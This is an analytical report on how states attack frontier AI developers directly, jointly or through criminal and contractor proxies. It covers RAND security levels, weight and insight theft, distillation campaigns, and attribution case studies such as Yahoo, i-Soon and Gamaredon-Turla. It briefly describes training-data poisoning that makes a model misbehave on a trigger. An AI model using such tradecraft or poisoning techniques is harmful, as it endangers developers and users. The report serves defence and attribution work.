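# How likely states are to attack AI developers jointly or through proxies, and what follows for security, attribution and deterrence

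## What joint and proxied operations are, and what attackers want from AI developers

Suppose a criminal breaks into an AI developer's network and keeps a way back in. The criminal offers this access for sale, and a front man for a foreign intelligence service buys it. Weeks later, the service's own hackers log in and copy the developer's newest model. Both the criminal and the intelligence service could be called the attacker.

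Suppose a criminal breaks into an AI developer's network and sells the access to a state's intelligence service, which then uses it. Both attacked the company, but it is harder to say whether they did so together. The seller may never have learned who was paying, and the service may have had no plans for the company until the offer appeared. One analyst will count this as a state working through a criminal, and another as a state working alone with a bought tool. Their figures for how often states attack AI developers through proxies will then differ widely, even though they agree on the facts.

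Governments have hacked foreign companies for decades, and they do not always use their own staff. A proxy is a person or group outside a state's own services that carries out all or part of an operation for the state's benefit. In a proxied operation, a proxy does all or part of the work, and a state directs, pays for or knowingly supports it. In a joint operation, two or more states knowingly cooperate.

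### The event to be estimated

Much of the disagreement about how likely such operations are comes from people estimating different events. A usable definition of the event is that, within a stated period, a state attempts an operation against a developer of frontier AI models (models at least as capable as the best of their time) and either uses a proxy for some of the work or has another state as a knowing partner.

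For its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND asked experts how likely a single operation was to carry out a given attack. RAND warned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2 per cent and *n* at 50, that comes to about 64 per cent, so a theft would be likely even though each operation would probably fail.

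Attackers who compromise a program that thousands of firms run will hit some AI developers by accident. Those cases count as attacks on AI developers only if the intruders then go after something the developer holds. A break-in at a cloud host or contractor also counts, provided the intruders were after the developer's models or secrets.

An estimate also has to specify whether it covers all operations or only those that become public. According to RAND, most campaigns by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The true number of operations should therefore be well above the number publicly attributed, although forecasts can be checked only against the public ones.

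An operation counts as "joint or proxied" if it is either one, so the probability of this category is at least as high as that of proxied operations alone. It could be high even if no two states had ever cooperated.

### Five kinds of operation

- A state acts alone when its own services carry out the whole operation with their own means.
- A state uses a proxy when a contractor, a criminal group or some other outsider does part of the work and the state directs, pays for or knowingly supports it.
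- Groups of one state pool their means when, for example, two hacking units under the same government use the same malware (shared tooling), or one unit lets the other into a network it has already entered (shared access).
- Two states cooperate when both know of the operation and each contributes something to it, such as an entry point, a tool, money or people.
- Tacit coordination occurs when states or groups adjust to one another's operations without an agreement. A service might notice that a foreign rival is already inside a developer's network, and time its own attempt for the week when the defenders are busy.

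One operation can belong to several of these kinds. A contractor working for one state may enter through access that another state's service supplied, which makes the operation both proxied and joint. Similarities between operations are weak evidence of cooperation. Two groups may have the same tool because both bought it or because it leaked, and two states may target the same developer in the same month because both want what it has.

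The sale of the foothold narrowly meets the definition of a proxied operation above, because the state paid and an outsider broke in. An analyst who requires that the state asked for the break-in beforehand would say that the state acted alone. An engineer bribed by a foreign service is similarly hard to classify. Read literally, the definition makes that engineer a proxy, but intelligence services have always recruited insiders, so anyone who counts them will get a very high figure for proxied operations and should explain where it came from.

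"Proxy" has no universally accepted definition, as Chatham House, the London policy institute, noted in its study of Russian cyber proxies. The study built on the scholar Tim Maurer's formula, "actor B acting for actor A", and sorted proxies by their tie to the state. Intelligence services closely direct some proxies. The state tolerates others, including criminals and politically motivated hackers, to varying degrees. Commercial enablers, such as hosting companies, sell to anyone and have no direct tie to the state.

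Companies that track hackers, including Google, Microsoft and Recorded Future, start by observing hackers' choice of targets, their timing, and overlaps in their tools and infrastructure. They say how confident they are in a probable link to a state, and avoid asserting a chain of command unless the evidence is overwhelming. Chatham House pointed out that public evidence often shows that a group's actions align with a state's goals without showing that the state ordered them. Alignment alone does not make a proxied operation. A government runs one if it shelters criminals in return for a copy of what they steal from an AI company, but not if it merely ignores the theft. How much control a state must have to be legally responsible is a separate question.

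### What there is to take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND concentrated on weights because they embody nearly the whole cost of training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to produce a thousand tokens, about 750 words. Those figures are old, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using one attracts thieves. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which gives an alert security team some chance of noticing a copy as it leaves the network.

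*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better, such as architectures, methods of cleaning data and ways of running a finished model more efficiently. The study measures their value in computing power saved. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the amount needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Insights are also harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most important could be learned from a single overheard phone call. Experts at the study's workshop consistently ranked human intelligence (bribery, planted job candidates, a friendly conversation at a conference) as the top threat.

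Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen insight is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a thief who has them can use it in successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief who lacks these resources might still sell the insight to a better-equipped actor. So the thief and the beneficiary may be different parties for commercial reasons, even when nobody set out to hide who benefits.

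Distillation means collecting one model's answers to a great many questions and training a second model on them, which copies capabilities without access to the first model's weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get cheaper versions. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the hostile variant as an "attack" that captures a model's outputs and tries to understand its reasoning before training a different model. The American agencies accused six China-based AI firms of large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). When a firm distils a competitor's model to improve its own product, the campaign is a proxied operation if the state directed it, paid for it or knowingly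 supported it, but not merely because the firm's government welcomes the result.

### Copying, sabotage, extortion and surveillance

Most writing on AI security focuses on copying. A state might copy a model to remove its safeguards, or to use an unreleased model for its own research. It has less reason to offer the model to the public, since the developer could then recognise it. A laboratory's unpublished results are also worth copying. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened cryptographic systems. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, noted that an adversary who obtained those discoveries could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive Western data. The attacker would need to take only a few pages of mathematics, rather than terabytes of data.

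Sabotage harms the developer without giving the attacker anything to take away. A saboteur might corrupt training data so that the finished model misbehaves in response to a certain trigger, or spoil a training run that has already taken months. A state that lacks the chips to use stolen weights may gain more from slowing a rival than from copying it. RAND's study did not cover the integrity or availability of models, or the poisoning of training data, so a good rating on its scale does not assure protection against sabotage.

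Extortion, in which attackers threaten to publish a company's model weights unless it pays, is mainly a criminal aim. It is hard to combine with espionage, because an extortionist has to reveal the break-in to get paid, while an intelligence service usually wants its access to stay secret. A state that hires criminals may therefore be working with people who want something different from the same intrusion, so a ransom note is poor evidence that no state was involved.

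Surveillance means watching the company itself, including its staff, its plans and customers' conversations with its models. Much of it needs no hacking. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that had made state espionage a concern in Silicon Valley. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

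### Developers in every country

The published cases mostly concern American companies, but the definitions apply to developers in any country, and Chinese developers also have things worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. They credit algorithmic innovation for at least part of this. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so there is no reason to steal them, but its unpublished methods, its next model and its users' data are still worth stealing.

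In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and the warning is not evidence of an attack on a Chinese developer. But it suggests that Chinese services have a motive to look closely at American laboratories, and American services have a similar interest in Chinese ones.

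A developer's own government can also be the attacker. RAND assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, and cautioned that companies' weights would be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets at home.

### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

RAND sorted operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. The resources in the table are rough upper bounds for one operation.

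| Class | Typical operation | People, time and budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop it |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 can likely stop it |
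| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 can likely stop most |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | SL5 could plausibly stop most |

The wording is weaker for the highest security level, SL5, which promises only a plausible defence against most OC5 operations. The OC classes rate operations rather than attackers, even though each names a typical attacker. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, and they can also make cheap OC2 attempts.

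RAND's scale assumes that attackers in OC1 to OC3, apart from insiders, start with no access to the target. This assumption matters for proxied operations because attackers can buy access. Ten professionals with a million dollars who begin inside the network are more dangerous than the OC3 label implies, and the label does not show what they paid for that access.

The scales date from 2024 and were still the common measure in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) called them "widely accepted" when reporting on security reviews that placed both companies at or just below level three. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its term from RAND, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes unchanged while adding a parallel set of levels for insights.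 The head counts, which measure an operation by the number of skilled people behind it, are probably the most outdated part, because AI systems that find software flaws on their own let a smaller team do the same work.

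## How states use criminals and contractors

A state can tolerate criminals who already attack a foreign company, encourage them, buy what they have stolen, give them targets, or put them to work under its own officers. A closer relationship gives the state more control over the operation, but it also leaves more messages and payments for investigators to find.

### From toleration to direct control

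| Relation | What the state does | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toleration | Leaves criminals alone as long as they spare domestic targets | Costs for its rivals at no expense, and a pool of skilled people to draw on later | Criminals pick the targets and may cause a crisis the state did not want |
| Encouragement | Praises, publicises or funds sympathetic groups without choosing their targets | Cheap disruption that looks like popular support | Groups that want attention exaggerate, misjudge and hit the wrong victims |
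| Purchase | Buys access, tools or data that somebody else obtained | Time, and an entry that looks like ordinary crime | The seller may sell to others as well, or talk |
| Tasking | Names a target and pays or protects whoever attacks it | Labour and special skills, with a layer between the service and the break-in | The proxy learns what the state wants, and can use the access for business of its own |
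| Direct control | Has its officers plan and supervise while outsiders work alongside them | Outside skills with fewer surprises | Little deniability once anyone identifies the officers |

Toleration alone falls short of a proxied operation, but encouragement becomes one when the state knowingly provides money, tools or information.

Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) rated the Russian state's control over each type of proxy in their Chatham House study, *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*. They rated control as high to medium for outsiders commissioned by the intelligence services, medium for contractors and for ransomware gangs such as Conti and LockBit, and low to medium for patriotic hacktivists. They cautioned that one group can fit several types at once and can change type between operations. An analyst who has classified a gang under "toleration" therefore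 has to reassess that classification at its next attack.

Two of the hacktivist groups in the study, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn and NoName057(16), presented themselves as volunteers, but in December 2025 the US Justice Department alleged that the Russian government had backed both, including with money. The Ukrainian woman it charged with helping them pleaded not guilty.

WhisperGate is an example of direct state control. This malware looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it hit dozens of Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. The Justice Department charged five officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and one civilian, Amin Stigal, with conspiring to distribute it.

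Political scientists have tried to explain when a state accepts the risks of using proxies. Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) compares the state to an employer who cannot fully watch an employee. It distinguishes three relationships: delegation, in which the state keeps the proxy under tight control; orchestration, in which it supports a like-minded group without detailed orders; and sanctioning, in which it knowingly lets a group carry on. In *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan stress that a state gains skills and deniability from a proxy but gives up some control, because the proxy has its own aims and may take a crisis further than the state wants. If they are right, states should give proxies work whose failure they can tolerate and keep for themselves anything that might start a war.

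### Russia: protection in return for favours

According to *Hand and Glove* (2025), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, Russian criminals face neither prosecution nor extradition as long as they spare Russian targets and occasionally carry out a task for the state. Only 3.6 per cent of the cyber incidents that researchers traced to Russia hit domestic targets. The share was more than eight times as high for incidents traced to the United States.

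This protection does not extend abroad. Roman Seleznev, who stole credit card data on a large scale, escaped a planned arrest in Moscow in 2009 because contacts in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, warned him. In 2014, authorities in the Maldives caught him at American request while he was there on holiday.

The best-documented case of Russian officers working through criminals is the theft from Yahoo. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* (March 2017) sets out the allegations. Aleksey Belan, a hacker already under two American indictments, had escaped to Russia after an arrest elsewhere in Europe. Interpol had asked its members, including Russia, to detain him. According to the indictment, "Rather than arrest him, however, the FSB officers used him" (quoted in WGBH, 2017).

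The operation went in steps:

1. In November and December 2014 Belan copied at least part of Yahoo's user database, with details of more than 500 million accounts. He also got into the internal tool that Yahoo's staff used to manage accounts.
2. Belan and two FSB officers searched these for people of interest and forged cookies, the small files with which a browser proves that a user has already logged in. The cookies let them open at least 6,500 accounts without a password.
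3. When a target also had an account with another provider, such as Google, the officers asked Karim Baratov, a hacker living in Canada, to break into it. They gave Baratov more than 80 such accounts and paid a commission for passwords.

Baratov pleaded guilty in November 2017, so the tasking on his side of the operation is very well established. Belan and the two officers were in Russia, and no court has tested the allegations against them.

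*Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, uses leaked chats as evidence of links between Russian intelligence and Trickbot, the gang whose members developed the Conti ransomware. A senior member known as "Professor" supplied a list for the GRU to review. Professor also knew that contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, wanted information about COVID-19, though it is unclear whether Professor was their informant or was bribing them to avoid arrest. The gang reportedly targeted members of Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, for the FSB. It also broke into the American military contractor Academi in July 2020. The Russian government seems to have received the files, but it is not publicly known whether an official had asked for them.

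Recorded Future also looked at whom Russia arrests. In May 2024 Western police began Operation Endgame, a campaign against the suppliers and members of ransomware gangs. After it exposed the money-laundering services Cryptex and UAPS, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and seized $16 million in roubles. But the analysts saw no Russian action against four Trickbot members on the EU's most-wanted list. They concluded that the state had moved from passively tolerating criminals to managing them, which they call "controlled impunity". Under it, useful criminals keep their protection, and the authorities sacrifice the rest when foreign pressure grows. Bribery could also explain much of this pattern, since a rich ransomware gang can buy more protection than a payment service can. The analysts treat the arrests as indicators, not proof, of the state's priorities.

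Russia also works through companies, and analysts can easily name the wrong sponsor, as the case of Void Blizzard shows. This group, which Dutch intelligence calls Laundry Bear, steals email in bulk from governments and firms in NATO countries and Ukraine. SWP identified it as the hacking department of the GRU's Unit 26165. The Dutch government (2025) told parliament that a previously unknown Russian actor, very likely with state support, had attacked the Dutch police, but it did not name a Russian service. The Record's *Dutch intelligence unmasks previously unknown Russian hacking group 'Laundry Bear'* reports that the Dutch services, which discovered the group, saw an overlap in methods with APT28, the group that Western agencies link to Unit 26165, but considered the two to be different actors.

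A year later, American prosecutors charged Denis Obrezko, a former FSB officer and deputy director of the Russian technology firm Yutek-NN, and alleged that the firm had spied at the Russian government's behest (Raymond, *Russian man pleads not guilty in US cyber espionage case*, 2026). The security company Malfors then linked two of the firm's staff to email campaigns in 2021 against supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but had only low confidence that this work served the FSB and the presidential administration (*Identifying Yutek-NN Personnel Linked to Past Cyber Campaigns Serving Russian State Interests*, 2026). On this evidence, Void Blizzard is probably a contractor whose known personal ties are to the FSB, and analysts should drop the GRU label.

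### China: a market of contractors

China has turned its private hackers into an industry. SWP counts more than 100 companies working under the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. They compete to find software flaws and write attack tools, and now also carry out break-ins themselves. The ministry also gets a steady supply of flaws from hacking competitions and from a law that requires companies to report the flaws they find.

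The armed forces keep operations that could escalate, such as putting another country's critical infrastructure at risk, under the direct supervision of the Central Military Commission. This is roughly the division of labour one would expect from Borghard and Lonergan's argument. Copying an AI developer's models is espionage, so the ministry and its contractors would normally do it, but they might not be the ones to sabotage a training run.

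In February 2024 someone published the internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. They alleged that i-Soon billed its government clients between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Clients requested some of these break-ins, while i-Soon carried out others on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data. Prosecutors counted at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus that it had sold to or approached.

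A contractor can also create a danger that its client never asked for. In April 2020 a researcher at the company Sichuan Silence used a previously unknown flaw to attack 81,000 firewalls and get into the organisations behind them. When defenders began to repair the damage, the researcher deployed ransomware to cover the intrusion. SWP recounts that the US Treasury said in 2024 that the ransomware could have made an American energy company's oil rigs malfunction and put workers' lives at risk. The Treasury also described Chinese intelligence services as the firm's core clients, but that does not establish that any of them ordered the firewall attack, let alone the ransomware.

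### Iran: state hackers who supply criminals

In the best-known Iranian case, hackers working for the state also helped criminals. According to an August 2024 advisory from the FBI and two other American agencies, a group that security companies call Pioneer Kitten stole sensitive technical data for the Iranian government. It also gave access to networks it had entered to ransomware affiliates, who attack victims with a gang's malware and share the ransom with the gang. The group helped affiliates of ALPHV, NoEscape and RansomHouse lock victims' systems, and took a percentage of the ransom.

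The hackers did not tell these partners that they were in Iran. The FBI thought that the Iranian government had probably not approved the ransomware work, because the hackers worried that officials would notice their cryptocurrency. If so, the hackers were moonlighting from their work for the state, and the ransomware affiliates were not Iran's proxies. Contact between state hackers and criminals is therefore not enough to show that a state is using the criminals as proxies.

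The Mabna Institute is closer to an ordinary contractor. In 2018, American prosecutors charged nine Iranians connected with it, alleging that the group had stolen research from 144 American universities, much of it for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and had sold stolen material to customers in Iran. *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’* (Starks, 2026) reports that a further indictment of people affiliated with the institute followed in August 2026, and that the Treasury then imposed sanctions. AI laboratories also hold research, and a contractor that stole it could likewise supply the state and sell the same material to other customers.

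### North Korea: state crime with hired help

North Korea needs independent criminals less because its own services commit crimes for money. Andariel, a group linked to the country's main military intelligence agency, extorted American and South Korean healthcare organisations between 2021 and 2023. According to SWP, the group spent the ransoms on servers and other equipment later used in intrusions at armed forces and at missile, aerospace and uranium-processing companies.

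Andariel also seems to have done business with an outside gang, Play. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a 2024 attack that used Play's ransomware. Andariel had entered the victim's network in May through a compromised user account. In September an unidentified intruder came in through the same account, and the ransomware followed. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that Andariel and Play had collaborated, but could not tell whether Andariel had joined the attack as an affiliate or had sold its access. The shared account is better evidence of contact than shared malware, which anyone may have bought, but it does not show that Play was working for North Korea.

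North Korea's scheme for placing IT workers in foreign companies depends on help abroad. North Korean specialists take remote jobs under false identities, while local people, many of them unaware of whom they are helping, set up the laptops and file the employment papers. Investigators have found these laptop farms in at least eight American states, as well as in the United Kingdom, Poland and Romania. The workers belong to the state, so the helpers are the proxies. Some of the helpers know what they are doing. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned two Russians whom it accused of laundering about $3.5 million each for North Korean companies (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). The accusation did not extend to the Russian state.

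The workers' main purpose is to earn money, and their supervisors set them targets. But as employees they also have access that an outsider would have to break in to get. According to SWP, since late 2024 some workers have threatened to publish stolen data when discovered, and in rare cases they have threatened to pass their access to North Korea's hackers. Anthropic, which has reported job applicants with false identities, could lose far more from either than a few months' salary.

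### Telling tasking from moonlighting

Belan used the Yahoo break-in both to help the FSB officers and to make money for himself. He searched users' mail for credit card and gift card numbers, stole contacts from more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign, and earned commissions by redirecting some of Yahoo's search traffic. A defender who saw only this activity would have concluded that an ordinary criminal had got in.

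Analysts can start by asking who would want what was stolen. Russian journalists' mail has little resale value, so its theft suggests a state customer. But this clue is often ambiguous. The Yahoo conspirators also broke into the accounts of staff at an American airline and a Swiss bitcoin wallet firm, which could interest either a spy or a thief.

The order of events and the terms of payment are better evidence. A request made before the break-in indicates that the state ordered it, while an offer made afterwards indicates that the state bought what the hackers had already taken. A fee for each password, like the one Baratov received, shows that somebody had ordered the passwords. Defenders cannot find this evidence in the victim's network. It usually comes out years later, through leaks, confessions, seized devices and informants.

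Technical research linked many intrusions to a single group, Void Blizzard, but did not reveal who employed it. Investigators had to trace purchases. CyberScoop's *Russian national charged in connection with Void Blizzard espionage campaign* reports that the FBI's affidavit links Obrezko to the purchase of a server and domain names for the attacks. Prosecutors also allege that Obrezko's phone held AI-generated summaries of more than 13,000 emails stolen from members of an Eastern European parliament, Raymond reported. Those summaries have no obvious commercial buyer. The claim that the Russian government ordered the work is still an allegation.

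A state that protects a hacker may only be tolerating him. Russia's decision to ignore Interpol's notice for Belan was consistent with that, but FSB officers allegedly also gave him active support by telling him about the service's investigations and how it identifies hackers. The lack of arrests of Trickbot's leaders is well documented, but much of the evidence that the state gave the group tasks comes from what members told one another, and criminals have reasons to boast about their connections.

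A Chinese contractor may deploy ransomware to make money before defenders cut off its access, or to make espionage look like crime. A researcher at Sichuan Silence apparently used it to hide the evidence. An AI developer that finds ransomware on its network should still check whether anyone copied its models first.

### What states have trusted proxies with

AI developers need to know whether a state would assign a target as valuable as a frontier model to an outsider. Many of the known proxies attacked targets in bulk, which takes many people and where losing one victim hardly matters. Baratov got a list of mailboxes, and i-Soon sold inboxes by the piece. Void Blizzard relied mainly on stolen session tokens, which work like Yahoo's forged cookies, and probably used a criminal forum to buy the one that opened a Dutch police account. The FBI confirmed 11 American companies among the group's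 victims and thought that these were a fraction of the total.

In the Yahoo breach, FSB officers let Belan take the user database, the account management tool and the code for making cookies, all of which prosecutors treated as trade secrets. A thief at an AI developer would similarly want a large proprietary file and the software needed to use it. Belan already faced charges over intrusions at three American e-commerce companies, so the officers had picked a specialist. They also tolerated his spam and fraud, which could have exposed the operation. Even so, the conspirators kept their access to Yahoo's network until September 2016, almost two years after he copied the database.

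Still, the officers mainly used Yahoo to read particular people's mail, and they had other ways to reach some of those people, including through Baratov. A state that attacked an AI developer for its model weights would want the weights themselves. A careless proxy who set off an alarm might ruin the state's only chance to get them, and a successful one could keep a copy and sell it to a rival. These are good reasons for a state to use its own staff, or a company it can supervise closely.

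An operation that American officials exposed in August 2026 looks like the work of such a company. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) describes QTFY, a group that worked from a front company in Nanjing with Chinese government money and included former members of China's military. In September 2024 its hackers used several flaws unknown to the manufacturer to enter the networks of three of the US Energy Department's national laboratories. Kapko does not report which laboratories or what the intruders took. The department's laboratories are among the most sensitive research institutions in the United States, and the use of unknown flaws suggests that the state behind the operation considered them important targets.

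QTFY also did volume work. Its scanning system processed more than two million scanning and attack tasks on a single day in 2024. Volume work and the pursuit of valuable targets may therefore overlap, since a company that probes so widely will sometimes find an opening at a valuable target. It is less clear that QTFY was a proxy. It was a contractor if it had its own owners and business, but if it existed only as cover for an intelligence service, the state was acting alone.

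There is some evidence that states prefer to use their own people for the most dangerous work. In July 2026 the EU and the UK blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for an attack on Poland's energy grid the previous December that could have cut power to 500,000 people. Stan (2026), in *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem*, reports that their sanctions also covered criminals, hacktivists and a front company that recruited at Russian universities. Russia had these outsiders available, but the two governments say an FSB unit carried out the attack on the grid.

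A state that wants model weights would therefore most likely give the theft to its own officers or to a contractor it knows well, and use independent criminals for parts of the job, such as gaining initial access. It would trust an independent criminal with the whole theft mainly when, as with Belan, they had skills or access that the service lacked. This judgement is based on proxies who were caught, and careful contractors are harder to catch. QTFY, for example, kept working until 2026, although the FBI had been investigating it since at least 2019.

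## How hacking groups come to share tools and access

Hacking groups also get tools and access from one another, sometimes from groups that work for the same state. Investigators notice this when they find the same malware in two campaigns or two groups' malware on one computer. Such an overlap can happen in four ways, and only one of them, a handover of access, requires the groups to deal with each other.

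| Route | What happens | What investigators see | What it proves about cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common supplier | One developer or contractor equips several groups | The same private tool or relay servers in campaigns that otherwise differ | The groups share a source, but may never have had contact |
| Handover of access | One group lets another into a network it has already entered | One group's tool installs or starts the other's | The groups cooperated, unless one of them hijacked the other's tools |
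| Purchase | Groups buy from a vendor, a broker or a criminal forum | The same exploit with different servers, targets and final malware | Each group had a seller |
| Leak or theft | Someone publishes a tool, steals it or copies it from an attack | Unrelated groups start using it, often soon after publication | Nothing |

If an intelligence service has a contractor equip several of its units, the contractor is a common supplier, and those units are pooling their resources even if their hackers never speak to each other. A vendor that sells to anyone who pays doesn't link its customers in this way, because no intelligence service chose them.

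### Gamaredon and Turla

The best-documented case of one hacking group giving another access involves two Russian groups operating in Ukraine. Gamaredon attacks Ukrainian institutions in bulk, often with deceptive emails or infected USB drives. Turla is far more selective, and its past victims include the US Department of Defense. In 2025 the Slovak security company ESET reported that Gamaredon was giving Turla access to machines Gamaredon had compromised.

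In February of that year ESET had found both groups' malware on four machines in Ukraine. Gamaredon had installed a wide range of tools, while Turla had installed only Kazuar, a backdoor through which it could return and issue commands. On one machine ESET could reconstruct the order of events:

1. On 20 January Gamaredon installed PteroGraphin, a small program that fetches instructions from a page on the public web service Telegra.ph.
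2. On 11 February Turla installed Kazuar.
3. On 27 February PteroGraphin downloaded another Gamaredon tool, PteroOdd. Seventeen seconds later PteroOdd fetched a script that started Kazuar.
4. The next day PteroOdd started Kazuar again and sent a list of running programs to an outside server, most likely so that Turla's operators could check that their backdoor was working.

The first two dates come from file timestamps, which an intruder can falsify. ESET recorded the later events itself. It was not sure why Kazuar needed restarting, but thought it might have stopped working after the victim installed ESET's software.

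Gamaredon's tools then began to install Turla's backdoor as well as restart it. On 18 April PteroOdd started a chain of downloads that ended with an installer for Kazuar v2, an older branch that Turla still maintains. On 5 and 6 June ESET detected a third Gamaredon tool, PteroPaste, deploying Kazuar v2 on two machines.

Over 18 months, ESET detected Turla on only seven machines in Ukraine, while Gamaredon was compromising hundreds if not thousands. ESET concluded that Turla was interested only in specific machines, probably ones holding highly sensitive intelligence. ESET can detect infections only on computers that run its software, so both groups probably compromised more machines than it counted, but the difference is large enough to support its conclusion.

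Turla has often hijacked other hackers' systems, including those of an Iranian group, so ESET considered whether it had done the same to Gamaredon. This was technically possible because PteroGraphin contained a token for editing the web page it took instructions from, and anyone who extracted the token could have put their own commands there. But Turla would also have had to reproduce Gamaredon's whole chain of tools, which ESET thought unlikely. The June installations make hijacking even less likely, because Turla would have needed control of PteroPaste too.

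ESET thought it unlikely that Gamaredon had its own copy of Kazuar, because such a noisy group would hardly have limited the tool to a few victims. It concluded that cooperation was very likely. ESET had already shown in 2020 that Gamaredon provided access to another group, InvisiMole.

Both groups belong to the FSB. Britain attributes Turla to Centre 16, which the EU and the UK blamed for the attack on Poland's grid. Ukraine's security service attributes Gamaredon to officers of Centre 18 in occupied Crimea, and in 2018 it had already observed what looked like a joint campaign by the two centres. According to ESET, rivalries in Russian intelligence seem to arise mainly between services rather than inside them. The case is therefore strong evidence that groups within one agency share access, but only weak evidence that the FSB would share it with the GRU, and no evidence that Russia shares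 it with another state.

An AI developer could face the same combination. One group's crude malware on an engineer's laptop might give a much more careful group a way in. If the security team removed the obvious malware and closed the case, the second group's backdoor could keep running.

### Premier Pass: access passed between Chinese groups

Groups aligned with China may have a similar arrangement. Trend Micro's *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns* describes two cases in which a group called Earth Estries apparently gave another, Earth Naga, access to networks it had already broken into. The victims were a large mobile retail company in the Asia-Pacific region (November 2024) and a government agency in South-East Asia (March 2025).

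At the government agency, Earth Estries probably broke into a vulnerable internal web server in January and installed its own backdoor, CrowDoor. From 18 March it tried several ways to install another backdoor, ShadowPad, on machines inside the network. One copy arrived during a CrowDoor session on 27 March. Trend Micro linked the server that controlled ShadowPad to Earth Naga's known infrastructure.

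Trend Micro named the practice "Premier Pass-as-a-Service" and compared it to a theme park's fast pass, because the second group skips the work of breaking in and finding its way around. The company presents the service as a hypothesis based on a few incidents, though the name suggests an established business. It reports no payment or message between the two groups.

Trend Micro considers collaboration the more plausible explanation when three conditions hold:

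- Investigators find no sign that one group hijacked the other's tools or connections.
- The second group's malware arrives in the same process or network session as the first group's.
- The new malware, or the server controlling it, does not belong to the first group.

The presence of two groups at the same victim is not enough to meet these conditions. In 2025, Earth Estries and Earth Naga also both targeted one telecommunications provider in the Asia-Pacific region and another in a NATO country, but Trend Micro recorded those as separate compromises.

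It also sorted collaboration into four types:

| Type | What the groups share | Trend Micro's grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | A way in, such as the same vulnerable public server | Loose coordination, probably incidental |
| B | A compromised supplier, through which each distributes its malware | Strict coordination |
| C | Access inside the network, where one group installs the other's malware | Strict coordination |
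| D | An "operational box" that one group prepares for the other to work from | Strict coordination |

Trend Micro put its own cases in type C. It said Gamaredon and Turla would also belong there if ESET's findings were correct, but it could not confirm them. Trend Micro's grade for type B seems too high, because two groups could independently discover that the same supplier had poor security.

Type D is the hardest to detect. The second group can work through an ordinary cloud service, such as the remote connection feature of the code editor VS Code, so investigators have no suspicious server to trace. Many engineers at an AI developer use such tools every day, so defenders might see only one intruder, or none. Published cases therefore probably understate how often groups share access.

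### Quartermasters and relay networks

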